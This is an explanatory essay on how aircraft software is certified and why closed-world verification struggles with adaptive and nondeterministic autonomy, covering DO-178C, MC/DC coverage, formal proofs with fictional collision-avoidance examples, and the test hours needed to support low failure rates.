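# Closed-world verification and the certification of adaptive, nondeterministic aircraft autonomy

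## How aircraft software is approved, and what the terms mean

Aircraft software certification is the process by which an aviation authority accepts that an aircraft's software is safe enough for flight. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. A manufacturer gathers evidence, nearly all of it before the aircraft enters service, that the software behaves as specified under conditions engineers have listed in advance. The computer scientist John Rushby reported in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) that investigators had attributed no crash in passenger service to software error. But that was before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which automatic flight-control commands played a part.

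Closed-world verification checks a system against a list of expected conditions and behaviors, and treats anything outside the list as impossible. It is harder to rely on when a program learns or varies its response, or when an aircraft meets events or interactions that nobody listed. The National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014), written by a US expert committee, called traditional approval methods "incompatible" with adaptive and nondeterministic systems. Whether that is right depends partly on engineering and partly on what the terms mean, and people in the field use several of them in more than one sense.

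### From a hazard to an approved program

Consider a command that makes an aircraft climb or descend to avoid another one. When Rushby wrote, onboard systems already computed vertical escapes of this sort for emergencies, as a supplement to the separation that air traffic controllers provide. Suppose a manufacturer now wants the aircraft to fly the escape automatically. (The system and its numbers are fictional; the steps are the real ones.)

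The FAA certifies only complete aircraft or engines, not software on its own. Rushby explains that this is because many hazards have arisen from unforeseen interactions between supposedly separate systems. The FAA and the manufacturer agree on a certification basis, meaning the regulations that apply plus any special conditions, and the manufacturer proposes how it will comply. For large aeroplanes, the central rule on systems is section 25.1309 of the US regulations. The FAA's current circular on that rule, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes "acceptable means, but not the only means" of meeting it.

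The next step is a system safety assessment, which the final rule in the Federal Register (2024) defines as a structured process for identifying the risks in a design and showing that the systems meet their safety requirements. Engineers follow a recommended practice called ARP 4761 to work through the ways each function could fail. A function can be lost, malfunction, or do something unintended, and loss is often the least serious of the three. For example, if the collision-avoidance function stops working, the crew and controllers still have their ordinary means of keeping aircraft apart, but if it commands a climb into another aircraft's path, it may cause a collision.

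Engineers then grade each failure condition by its worst effect, and the more severe the effect, the less likely the failure must be. A catastrophic failure condition, one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, must be "extremely improbable", and no single failure may produce it. FAA guidance offers 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour as an aid to judging whether a condition meets that standard. Rushby derives the figure from a fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ flight-hours in total. The derivation assumes that each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions. If none of those hundred conditions is to occur in the life of the fleet, each can occur no more than about once in 10⁹ flight-hours.

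Engineers use the assessment to revise the design, following a companion practice, ARP 4754A. They might add a backup computer or a monitor that blocks implausible commands. At some point they reach components that they no longer analyse for safety. They write requirements for those components and demand that the implementation meet them. Software is one of these components, and the guidance for it is DO-178C, which followed DO-178B in 2012. DO-178C grades software by development assurance level (DAL), from A to E.

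| Level | Worst failure condition | Guideline probability per flight-hour | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 66 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 65 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 57 |
| D | Minor | none given | 28 |
| E | No safety effect | none | none |

The objectives are tasks such as reviewing requirements, controlling versions and testing the executable code. People outside the development team must carry out some of them. DO-178C changed the counts slightly but kept the scheme. Rushby describes DO-178C as mostly a set of supplements to the older text.

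If a wrong climb command could be catastrophic, the program that computes climb commands is Level A. Its developers might require it to command a climb when the other aircraft is within 25 seconds of closest approach, and either its predicted path passes below or it has signalled that it will descend. They turn this requirement into a detailed design, write code from the design, and base tests on the requirement. They must also keep records that link each step to the next in both directions, which is called two-way traceability. An inspector can then confirm that every requirement has code and a test, and that every piece of code serves a requirement. Sometimes the design creates a requirement that doesn't come from any higher-level one, such as a limit on how quickly a climb command may reverse. Engineers call this a derived requirement and must send it back for a system-level safety check.

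Manufacturer employees approved by the FAA do much of the oversight, reviewing the software project at set stages. At the end, the FAA approves the collision-avoidance program as one part of an approved aircraft.

The National Research Council defines verification as assuring that a product meets its specifications, and validation as assuring that it will fulfil its intended purpose. Verification checks that the program commands a climb exactly when the requirement calls for one, while validation checks whether 25 seconds leaves enough time to escape. Rushby concluded from incident reports, backed by anecdote, that essentially all flight software failures came from improper requirements and none from programming errors. The evidence is thin, since companies do not publish their internal data and outsiders learn only of failures that led to an incident. But it suggests that DO-178B was doing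 its intended task well, and that the problems arose earlier, when the requirements were written.

### Structural coverage

Developers derive tests from requirements and then measure how much of the code's structure those tests exercise. Level A requires a demanding form of this measurement, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). For each decision in the code, the tests must show that every condition in it can change the outcome by itself. The climb rule, A and (B or C), has three conditions. There are eight combinations of true and false values for these conditions, and testing four of them is enough for MC/DC.

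| Test | A: within 25 seconds | B: other aircraft will pass below | C: other aircraft has signalled a descent | Climb? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The outcome changes within each pair. Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy a weaker criterion, which requires only that the decision be true at least once and false at least once, even though C is false in both. The gap between MC/DC and testing every combination grows quickly with the number of conditions. A decision with 20 conditions has about a million combinations, but MC/DC can need as few as 21 tests.

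Rushby sees purposes in MC/DC beyond thorough testing. Developers derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code, so they can reach full coverage only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code. The measurement also exposes code that no requirement explains, because no test derived from a requirement will reach it. It cannot reveal an event missing from both the requirements and the code. For example, if neither mentions the case where the other aircraft signals a descent and then climbs, the four tests still pass and coverage is complete.

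### Why a level and not a failure rate

DO-178C assigns no failure rate to software at any level, and Level A software does not come with the demonstrated failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour that a newcomer might expect.

Part of the reason is the way software fails. Metal fatigues and components wear out, and engineers have long records of how often. Rushby's *Aircraft Software Certification* explains that a software bug is certain to cause its failure whenever similar circumstances recur, so chance lies in whether those circumstances arise. A failure rate for software is therefore meaningful, but it depends on both the program and its surroundings and may change when the surroundings do. It is also very hard to measure. In *Just-in-Time Certification* (2007), Rushby wrote that failure rates could not be accurately measured or predicted below about 10⁻³, which is a million times higher than the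 figure for catastrophic failures. DO-178C instead calls for evidence of correctness, and for more of it at higher levels.

Why should more evidence of correctness mean fewer failures? Rushby calls this a conundrum that has had scant attention, and he answers it with an idea from earlier work on software reliability. Call software perfect if it will never suffer a safety failure however long it runs. Perfect software cannot fail, so

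P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, given imperfect).

This simple version applies to a system that acts on separate demands. Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect, so they set the first factor to 1 and use extensive random testing to show that the second is below about 10⁻³. Aircraft certifiers in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, so they set the second factor to 1 and rely entirely on showing that the first is small. On this account, an assurance level expresses a degree of belief that the program has no dangerous flaw. Perfection is a stricter standard than correctness because it is judged against the requirements the developers should have written.

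Rushby doubts that Level A justifies a belief as strong as 10⁻⁹. From known incidents, he guesses that recent software may have failed about once in 10⁷ hours, or more often, and that the assurance process may deliver a probability of imperfection of only about 10⁻⁴, with massive system testing making up the difference. His *Just-in-Time Certification* cites more direct evidence for this doubt. Analysts ran automated checks on a variety of Level A and Level B avionics programs, found significant numbers of anomalies, and could discern no difference in the rate between the two levels. The link between a level and a failure rate is at best a reasoned judgement supported by a good service record.

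### The closed-world assumption

The phrase "closed world" comes from the logic of databases. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977; published in book form in 1978) defined it as a rule for answering questions, under which a positive fact is taken to be false if no proof of it exists. Reiter's example was an airline database. If it has no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, the user concludes that the flight does not. The rule is convenient because the database need not store the false statements about a subject, which vastly outnumber the true ones.

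The rule's drawback, as Reiter stated, is that it presumes total knowledge of the domain. *On Reasoning by Default* gives the example of a flight schedule whose compilers do not know whether Air Canada flies direct from Vancouver to Chicago. They leave the entry out, and the rule concludes that the airline has no such flight. The rule can even produce a contradiction. If a database records only that a flight leaves on Monday or Tuesday, neither day can be proved, so the rule denies both and contradicts the record.

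People in certification use the phrase more loosely, and often express the idea without it. In 2007, Rushby described certification as assuming "that the system is fixed" and that engineers can anticipate and counter every circumstance in advance. Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues wrote in *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (2015), a report for NASA, that current processes rest on specifying and verifying correct behaviour completely before operation. Neither description includes a rule for inferring that unlisted events are impossible, and an engineer who leaves an event out of a hazard analysis need not believe that it is. The effect is similar, though, because evidence about the listed conditions is treated as evidence about flight. Hazard analysis is also less closed than a timetable, because analysts look for broad classes of trouble, such as "loss of altitude data",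 which can include causes that nobody named.

Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, separated the closed-world assumption, which concerns facts, from the domain closure assumption, that the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist. An environment model (the description of weather, sensors, traffic and people in a proof or simulation) can be incomplete in either way. It may include every nearby aircraft but omit a manoeuvre that one of them can make, or it may omit a glider that carries no transponder. In certification, "closed world" usually covers both assumptions. Machine-learning researchers use the term differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) applies it to the assumption that training, test and operational data all come from one statistical distribution. This assumption can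 hold even when a rare event is absent from every test, because the event can still belong to the distribution. Below, the closed-world assumption means treating whatever the model or specification leaves out as impossible, and an unconsidered event is one outside the conditions on which the design and its evidence are based.

A partial answer is to define an operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which a system or component is designed to work, such as daylight, a band of altitudes and traffic that carries transponders. Operators can use the ODD to see where the evidence applies, but it does not keep the aircraft inside that range, and it may omit a condition that matters.

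### Fixed logic, frozen models and learning in service

Most certified flight software has fixed logic. Developers settle how inputs and internal state determine outputs before the software is approved, and this mapping does not change in service. An ordinary autopilot with fixed logic may still respond differently to the same altitude reading at two moments, because its internal state includes accumulated past errors.

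A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from hand-written rules, and it need not keep learning afterwards. AVSI's *AFE 87 Final Report* (2020), from an aerospace research cooperative, sets out one development process for machine learning with fixed run-time parameters and another for in-service updates. A component with fixed parameters is called a frozen model. Developers train it, stop the training, and submit the result for approval. Rivera and Dietrich wrote in their opinion essay *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems* (2020) that most developers using machine learning for autonomy intended to use frozen models. They would collect flight data, retrain on the ground, and certify the new version before release. A product could then improve for years without any aircraft flying software that changed itself.

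A learned component is still hard to approve after it has been frozen. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out that a neural network has no low-level design that an inspector can trace from requirements to code, because its behaviour depends on numerical weights produced by training. This problem would remain even if the network always gave the same output for the same input. Standards bodies are drafting new guidance for such components.

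### Three senses of nondeterminism

Engineers who write formal models use "nondeterminism" to mean unspecified choice. A model of a collision-avoidance encounter may allow the other aircraft to climb, descend or hold its height at each step, without assigning probabilities to these options. A proof then has to cover every possible sequence of choices. Engineers use this kind of nondeterminism in verification to avoid assuming more about the world than anyone knows. The flight program inside such a model may still be deterministic.

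Randomness in execution means that the same program can produce different outputs from the same inputs and internal state, perhaps because it draws random numbers or because parallel processes finish in a varying order. A test that passed once may fail when repeated, even if nothing has changed.

People also call a system nondeterministic when they mean they cannot predict it. Its inputs may fully determine its output, yet nobody can tell what the output will be without running the program. This unpredictability depends on the observer as much as on the machine, and large conventional programs can be unpredictable in the same way.

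A frozen neural network can be deterministic. Its weights and sequence of arithmetic operations are fixed, so the same input gives the same output if the hardware performs the operations in the same order. Some parallel processors vary the order, which makes rounding errors differ slightly from run to run. Some designers also add random sampling. Both are implementation choices that developers can avoid, and neither results from the network having learned its weights.

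Published accounts often confuse these senses. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* says that a trained network does not satisfy the assumption that the same input produces the same output, but the reasons it gives are about traceability. Rivera and Dietrich define nondeterministic systems as those whose output cannot be predicted, then present freezing as the way developers deal with them. Freezing stops the learning, but it does not remove a random draw from the program or make a large network easier to predict.

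### The claim of 2014

The National Research Council's committee studied what it called increasingly autonomous systems, a range that runs from today's autopilots towards aircraft that need no pilot. It defined adaptive systems as those that modify their behaviour in response to their external environment. They learn from operational or simulated experience, so their response to a given set of inputs varies over time. Nondeterministic systems, which may or may not be adaptive, "will not always respond in precisely the same way" even to identical inputs, because of random influences from their internal architecture or their surroundings.

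Both definitions are broad. The definition of nondeterminism covers disturbances from outside the machine as well as randomness in execution. The definition of adaptation mentions simulated experience, so it is unclear whether a model trained in simulation and then frozen would count as adaptive.

The committee concluded from these definitions that traditional methods of verification, validation and certification are "incompatible" with adaptive systems, because the methods assume that a given input produces a predictable output, within measurement error. It also called them incompatible with nondeterministic systems, whose responses are uncertain, and thought that new methods for complex nondeterministic systems might be even harder to develop. The committee argued from principle and did not go through the objectives of DO-178B one by one. *Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems*,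 a 2013 NASA contractor report, had examined the relevant objectives and traced the difficulty more narrowly to requirements-based testing, which assumes that software does not adapt. It suggested additional ways to satisfy the affected objectives.

The committee listed fourteen barriers to autonomy in civil aviation, from radio bandwidth to privacy. It declined to rank them individually, but it picked out four as particularly challenging because they stand in the way of showing that advanced systems will make aviation safer and not less safe:

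- Decision making by adaptive and nondeterministic systems, for which the field had no generally accepted practices of design, implementation or testing.
- Verification and validation. The committee described the approach of DO-178B as extensive examination and testing of every logic path, and judged that it would not scale to the most complex software. It added that even a statistical evaluation of behaviour might not be adequate.
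- The certification process, which had no agreed methods for highly autonomous systems and no settled reliability measures to apply to them.
- Trust. The committee held that verification, validation and certification are "necessary but not sufficient" for it, and that people would have to estimate the bounds of a system's performance much as they learn what to expect of other people.

Complexity, which dominates the second item, can defeat path-by-path testing in a program with perfectly fixed logic.

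The committee expected adaptive and nondeterministic systems to bring enough benefit to justify the research. It noted that the FAA had already found ways to approve fly-by-wire controls and composite materials, which had also once lacked accepted methods of approval. The National Research Council ranked a project to characterise and bound the behaviour of adaptive and nondeterministic systems over their whole life cycle among the most urgent and most difficult research projects. The project called for methods that go beyond comparing inputs with outputs.

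## What an exhaustive proof covers and what it leaves out

Formal verification is one way to go beyond comparing a program's inputs with its outputs. Engineers describe the program and its surroundings mathematically, then prove that a property holds in every case the description allows. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) reports that such methods have had some success in providing strong guarantees for operating system kernels, cryptographic protocols and drone control software.

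Call the model of the system M, the environment model E and the property P. A proof establishes

M ∥ E ⊨ P

which means that M, running together with E, satisfies P. Both M and E are pieces of mathematics. To conclude anything about a flight, an engineer needs two further premises: that the aircraft behaves as M describes, and that the world stays within E. If the world does something that E excludes, the theorem is still true, but nothing follows from it about that flight, which may end well or badly.

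*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) gives a small example in which a robot searches a grid for a person. The proof that the robot will find the person holds if the sensors and motors work correctly and the person does not move. Without that last assumption the proof fails, because the two may never be in the same square at the same time.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write out the step from model to world. They separate an abstract guarantee, which a proof establishes for a model, from an operational guarantee, which is a claim about a real system in its real surroundings. An assumption A connects them:

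(the model satisfies the abstract guarantee) and (A holds) ⇒ (the real system satisfies the operational guarantee).

If A fails, the real system may still be safe, but the proof is no longer a reason to think so.

Research papers state some parts of A more often than others. Li and his co-authors extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 research papers on control, verification and run-time assurance, published between 2014 and 2024. More than half of the labels they gave the assumptions concerned the mathematical model. Only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception, although safety was the most common guarantee and often depends on what the sensors detect. Assumptions about human behaviour were also rare, probably partly because the survey left out research on human interaction. A manufacturer's certification file may well record more than a research paper does. Still, *Combining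 Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021) reports that software engineers rarely document environment assumptions in full and often lack the information to do so. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) says the most significant barrier to certifying autonomous systems is making sure that the assumptions from earlier stages of engineering agree with the formal model.

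### An encounter small enough to check completely

In the earlier collision-avoidance example, now with fictional numbers, the model tracks the aircraft's height relative to the other aircraft, the intruder. It uses 21 bands of 50 feet, from 500 feet below to 500 feet above, and the end bands include anything further away. It also counts down to closest approach in two-second steps, from 40 steps to zero, which gives 41 values. In each step, the aircraft can climb 100 feet, hold its height or descend 100 feet, and the intruder can climb 50 feet, hold or descend 50 feet. That makes 21 × 41 × 3 × 3 = 7,749 states.

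The program's rule, M, is to climb if the aircraft is level with or above the intruder, and otherwise to descend. E allows the intruder any of its three behaviours at every step. P requires a vertical gap of at least 200 feet at closest approach if at least four steps remain when the program takes over.

A model checker tests such a claim automatically. It begins with every permitted starting state, works out every state that can follow, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. *Model Checking*, the 2007 Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, explains that if the property fails, the checker produces a counterexample, an execution that exposes the source of the problem.

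It finds no counterexample here, and we can check why by hand. If the aircraft is level with the intruder or above it, the aircraft climbs 100 feet each step while the intruder climbs at most 50, so the gap grows by at least 50 feet. If the aircraft is below, the same happens in the other direction. Four steps are therefore enough to reach a gap of 200 feet, even from a level start. This argument is also an exhaustive proof, although it doesn't list the states, and it would still work with a thousand height bands.

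Even this result does not apply directly to real aircraft. The band marked 200 feet covers gaps from 175 to 225 feet, so the actual gap could be as small as 175 feet. The result also assumes the four-step condition. Li and colleagues found that many published safety guarantees hold only from stated starting conditions, though a reader could easily mistake them for guarantees about the whole operating range.

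### Nondeterminism and the 2014 claim

The intruder in this model is nondeterministic, in the sense that E leaves its choices open. Over 40 steps it has 3⁴⁰ possible sequences of moves, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, which is too many to fly. The checker covers them all by examining at most 7,749 states. Many sequences lead to the same state, and what can happen from a state doesn't depend on which sequence led to it, so the checker needs to examine each state only once.

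The program can also be nondeterministic. Suppose it chooses at random whether to climb or descend when the two aircraft are level. The checker follows both branches. Either one opens a gap of at least 50 feet in the first step, and P still holds.

This counts against the National Research Council's 2014 claim as it applies to nondeterministic systems. Unpredictable output is a problem for a test with one expected answer, but exhaustive verification instead needs a model that includes every branch the program can take. The committee itself wanted to judge such systems by whether they consistently produce an acceptable outcome, and P defines such an outcome.

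An exhaustive proof has two limits. First, it does not cover sources of randomness that engineers left out of the model, such as two processors that occasionally finish in an unexpected order. Second, if the model only lists the permitted branches, without probabilities, engineers can prove that an event never happens in the model, but not that it happens less than once in 10⁹ hours. For that, they need a probabilistic model and a source for its probabilities.

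### State explosion

Size is a much more serious obstacle to exhaustive checking than nondeterminism. Adding twenty yes/no conditions to the encounter, such as whether the landing gear is down or the transponder is working, raises the number of states from 7,749 to about 8.1 billion, because each condition doubles it. Twenty is a small number for an aircraft. Researchers call this growth state explosion.

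One response is symbolic model checking, which uses a logical formula to represent a whole set of states instead of storing each state individually. The formula "the aircraft is above the intruder and four steps remain" leaves out all twenty extra conditions, so it covers every combination of them. The checker computes the next set of states directly from the formula. *Symbolic Model Checking: 10²⁰ States and Beyond* (Burch et al., 1992) presented a general version of the technique that stores the formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs that share repeated parts. The number of states then matters less than the size of the diagrams, which depends on the structure of the system. Methods that keep the diagrams small for computer circuits may not work for a different kind of design.

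The other main response is abstraction, which merges states or removes details. If the simplified model allows everything that the detailed one does, a safety proof for the simplified model also holds for the detailed one. The simplified model may also allow more, so the checker may raise false alarms, which are counterexamples that the detailed system could never produce. Someone also has to show that the simplified model allows everything the detailed one does. For example, if lowered landing gear keeps the aircraft from climbing 100 feet in a step, removing the gear from the encounter model excludes a case that can happen, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

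These methods make much larger models checkable, but the amount of computation still depends on the design, and neither method can add a behaviour that E leaves out.

### Checking one component at a time

Engineers can also avoid a huge combined model by splitting the system up. In assume-guarantee reasoning, they check one component and put an assumption in place of the rest. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write the claim as a triple, ⟨A, M, P⟩. It means that whenever component M is part of a system that satisfies A, the system also satisfies P. So A is the environment model for that component, and "environment" includes the other parts of the same aircraft. The simplest rule joins two components:

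if ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, then ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩.

Here "true" stands for no assumption. If M₁ is safe whenever A holds, and M₂ always makes A hold, the two together are safe.

Păsăreanu's team used the rule on an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance and angle from the centre line. M₁ was the controller and the aircraft's motion, and M₂ was the camera and the network. P required the aircraft to stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

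They first assumed perfect perception, and the checker reported no errors. Then they modeled the network's estimates as a nondeterministic choice among all possible values, which covers even the worst network. From this they computed the weakest assumption, meaning the least that the network must do for P to hold. This assumption doesn't require every estimate to be accurate, because some wrong estimates still lead the controller to a safe command. With three possible sideways positions, M₁ had 99 states and the computation took less than a tenth of a second. With 101 positions, M₁ had 92,709 states and the computation took 82 seconds. The number of states grows roughly as the square of the number of positions, because the model tracks both the real position and the estimated one.

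Păsăreanu and her colleagues did not prove that M₂ satisfies the assumption. They considered a formal check infeasible because the network is complex and the camera and the random conditions around it are hard to model. They proposed monitoring the assumption during operation instead, and used the network's results on 11,108 images to estimate how often it would be violated. For both versions of the network they tried, the probability of at least one violation approached 1 as the run got longer. The aircraft may still stay on the taxiway after a violation, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will.

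The proven half has its own environment model. In the coarsest version, the aircraft starts on the centre line and no crosswind or other disturbance can push it off, so the system would remain safe even if the network output "centred and straight" at every step, whatever the camera showed.

### Unlisted events, interactions and changed logic

Suppose the intruder in the vertical encounter climbs 100 feet in one step, an event that E does not list. If the aircraft start at the same altitude, the program commands a climb, both aircraft rise together, and the gap is still zero at closest approach. The program followed its rule exactly and the proof is still valid, but the proof doesn't apply because this climb is an unconsidered event. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* that designers cannot model aspects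 of the environment that nobody knows about, so they have to rely on their expectations of what could happen.

Now suppose that both aircraft carry the program. They are level, so each climbs 100 feet per step and they meet, just as before. This time nobody outside the design did anything strange, and both programs behaved as specified. But each program's safety proof assumed that the other aircraft would climb no faster than 50 feet per step, and each program broke the other's assumption. Engineers need a proof about the pair, or a rule that sends one aircraft up and the other down, rather than a longer list of odd things that pilots do.

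*Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) studies components that each guarantee something only as long as their environment satisfies an assumption. It examines when two such components can rely on each other without circular reasoning. For example, suppose two processes both start with an output of zero, and each guarantees to keep its output at zero for at least one step longer than the other does. Neither can change first without violating its guarantee while the other's still holds, so both outputs stay at zero forever. But if each process guarantees only that its output will eventually become one if the other's does, both outputs can stay at zero forever without violating either guarantee. Two aircraft that each give way once the other has given way would have the same problem.

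Abadi and Lamport's theorem requires, among other things, that the components' guarantees together imply each component's assumption. The two collision-avoidance programs fail this requirement because neither program's assumptions include a climb of 100 feet. Engineers can discover this kind of failure on paper before flight, but only if they have both specifications and know that the two systems will meet. That is difficult if different companies built the systems and neither wrote its assumptions down.

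A third kind of failure can occur even if the environment does only what E allows. Suppose the program learns in service and, after many uneventful encounters, settles on gentler climbs of 50 feet per step. An intruder can then stay level with the aircraft by climbing 50 feet per step, a move that E includes. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to the program as it was before it learned. According to *Assured Autonomy* (2020), perhaps the most remarkable difference between autonomous systems and conventional safety-critical ones is that the knowledge a formal proof assumes can change at run time, so verification during design is likely to be insufficient.

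The 2014 claim is therefore stronger for adaptive systems than for nondeterministic ones, but it still needs qualification. Engineers can include the learning in M and prove P for every setting that the learning could reach. Checking those settings one by one is infeasible even for small learners. Ten adjustable parameters of 8 bits each have 2⁸⁰ settings, about 1.2 × 10²⁴, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 38 million years. But a single argument may cover all of them. If no setting can reduce the program's climbs and descents below 100 feet per step, or change when it chooses each, the gap still grows by at least 50 feet per step and P holds whatever the program learns. Learning can invalidate the proof only if it can change something the proof depends on. Freezing the program also prevents this, but a frozen program is just as exposed to a fast-climbing intruder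 or to a second copy of itself.

### Why not enlarge the environment model?

Designers can often handle an unlisted event by adding it to E and proving the theorem again. In the encounter, adding a 100-foot climb to the intruder's list lets the checker find the collision, and the designers can then look for a better rule. One candidate is to climb only if the aircraft is already at least 200 feet above the intruder, and otherwise to descend. The intruder still can't descend faster than 50 feet per step, so a descending aircraft always gets away. In the worst case, the aircraft starts 150 feet above the intruder and has to get 200 feet below it, gaining only 50 feet per step. This takes seven steps, compared with four under the old rule.

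Then somebody points out that intruders can descend quickly too.

| Intruder's permitted moves in each step | States | What a proof can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Climb 50 feet, hold, descend 50 feet | 7,749 | The original rule meets P with 8 seconds' warning |
| The same, plus climb 100 feet | 10,332 | The original rule fails, but the new rule meets P with 14 seconds' warning |
| The same, plus climb 100 feet and descend 100 feet | 12,915 | No rule meets P from a level start |

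In the last row, the intruder can copy whatever the aircraft does. The checker explores every permitted branch, including the one in which the intruder matches the aircraft's every move and the gap stays at zero. Neither more warning time nor a cleverer program helps unless the aircraft can move faster than the intruder. E has become too permissive for any proof of P to exist. The amount of computation is not the problem, since the model has only one and two-thirds times as many states as the original.

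Abadi and Lamport say that no system will behave as intended in a "sufficiently hostile environment". Their example is a digital circuit whose input should be 0 or 1 but has a voltage halfway between. No design can be expected to give a proper output for an improper input, so the specification has to exclude it. Some exclusions are therefore legitimate and unavoidable. It still matters whether the excluded behaviour is rare enough or something else deals with it, but the proof of P cannot establish either.

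The list of things to consider also has no natural end. The intruder might report an altitude that is 300 feet wrong, it might be towing a glider, or it might be two aircraft in close formation that appear as one. The computer scientist John McCarthy called this the qualification problem. *Circumscription* (1980) illustrates it with crossing a river by rowing boat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and compatible, and however many conditions one writes down, somebody can still think of another. McCarthy proposed a formal rule for concluding that the only obstacles are those the known facts imply. The rule is sensible for a reasoner that has to act on incomplete information, but it is closely related to Reiter's closed-world assumption. An engineer who uses it to finish the list has therefore assumed that the list is complete, which is what needed to be shown.

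Engineers can instead weaken P. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) uses "passive safety", which requires that a system not actively collide with obstacles. This is easier to prove in changing surroundings because the system isn't responsible for everything others do. A ground robot can often satisfy it by stopping. The property is less useful for an aeroplane in cruise, which can't stop, though a hovering drone might be able to use a version of it.

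*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) proposes proving a probabilistic safety guarantee in one environment, then using data from a new environment to test whether the model is still valid there. The guarantee weakens gradually as the model becomes less likely to be valid. This is more informative than an all-or-nothing assumption, and it suits changes that engineers can sample, such as different lighting. It probably would not help with an event that is missing from both the model and the new data.

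McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, consider it unrealistic to assume that autonomous systems always stay within their intended operating domain. Their safety process has a separate phase for operation outside it, where developers must argue that the system preserves safety when handing control to a person would be impracticable or unethical. That seems right, but it requires some description of conditions outside the domain, which brings back much of the original difficulty. Leahy and colleagues add that a system can be outside its operating envelope, or the model of the envelope can be wrong. They want methods to distinguish the two, and say that existing techniques for detecting unfamiliar data or broken requirements weren't designed to detect a model that no longer matches reality.

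### What designers mean and what they write down

Even with a perfect E, P would be incomplete, because in the encounter it covers only the other aircraft. Suppose the aircraft is 300 feet above the ground and slightly below the intruder. The original rule commands a descent of 100 feet per step, so with more than three steps to go, the aircraft hits the ground. If the model allows altitudes below ground level, the vertical gap keeps growing and P holds. The designers assumed that avoiding a collision includes not flying into the ground, but they did not write that into P.

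Adding the ground to the requirements is easy, but it is harder to be sure that nothing else is missing from them, which is the qualification problem again. The revised rule can also send an aircraft that is 150 feet above an intruder down through the intruder's altitude, a manoeuvre alarming enough that a pilot would want a good reason for it. P contains no preference for the less alarming of two safe manoeuvres, so a proof of P does not distinguish between them.

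Autonomy widens this gap because the software takes over decisions that nobody previously had to specify. McDermid's team describe autonomous systems as pursuing objectives that people can define only partially or implicitly. A person asked to drive from York to London fills in the details on the way, but for a machine, somebody must decide them beforehand or train it on data from which it will produce acceptable decisions. Leahy and co-authors similarly observe that people expect a human decision maker to take a "reasonable" course of action, and can often recognise one, but find it very difficult to turn that expectation into requirements.

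Engineers can state some requirements precisely but cannot prove them directly. Leahy and colleagues give the example of fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Measuring that rate directly would require fielding the unverified system for a very long time, so engineers break the requirement down into requirements for the sensors, actuators and control system, and verify those. The breakdown must also be correct and complete. Leahy and colleagues list checking this as an open research problem for systems that interpret scenes and make their own plans.

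## What testing and coverage of operating conditions can show

If nobody can list every event an aircraft may meet, engineers could fly the aircraft, or a good simulation of it, for a long time and count the failures. Nondeterminism is not a major obstacle, because a program that makes random choices still has a failure rate. The main issues are how many hours the test takes and which operating conditions those hours represent.

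### How long a failure-free test must be

Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. Its chance of running for n hours without failing is then e^(−λn). Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, derive this from a simple model in which the program receives a steady stream of inputs and each input has the same small chance of making it fail. To find the rate that a clean test can support, set that chance to 5%:

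e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

A test of n hours without a failure supports a failure rate below 3/n per hour with 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were above 3/n, the program would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/n, because that probability also depends on what one believed before the test.

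| Failure rate to support, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one copy running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

The first row is close to the limit of accurate measurement that Rushby gave in 2007. Even a fleet that flew 10⁷ hours over its whole life without a failure would support a failure-rate bound of only 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 300 times too weak for a catastrophic failure condition, and the evidence would be complete only when the last aircraft retired. A single failure during the test raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

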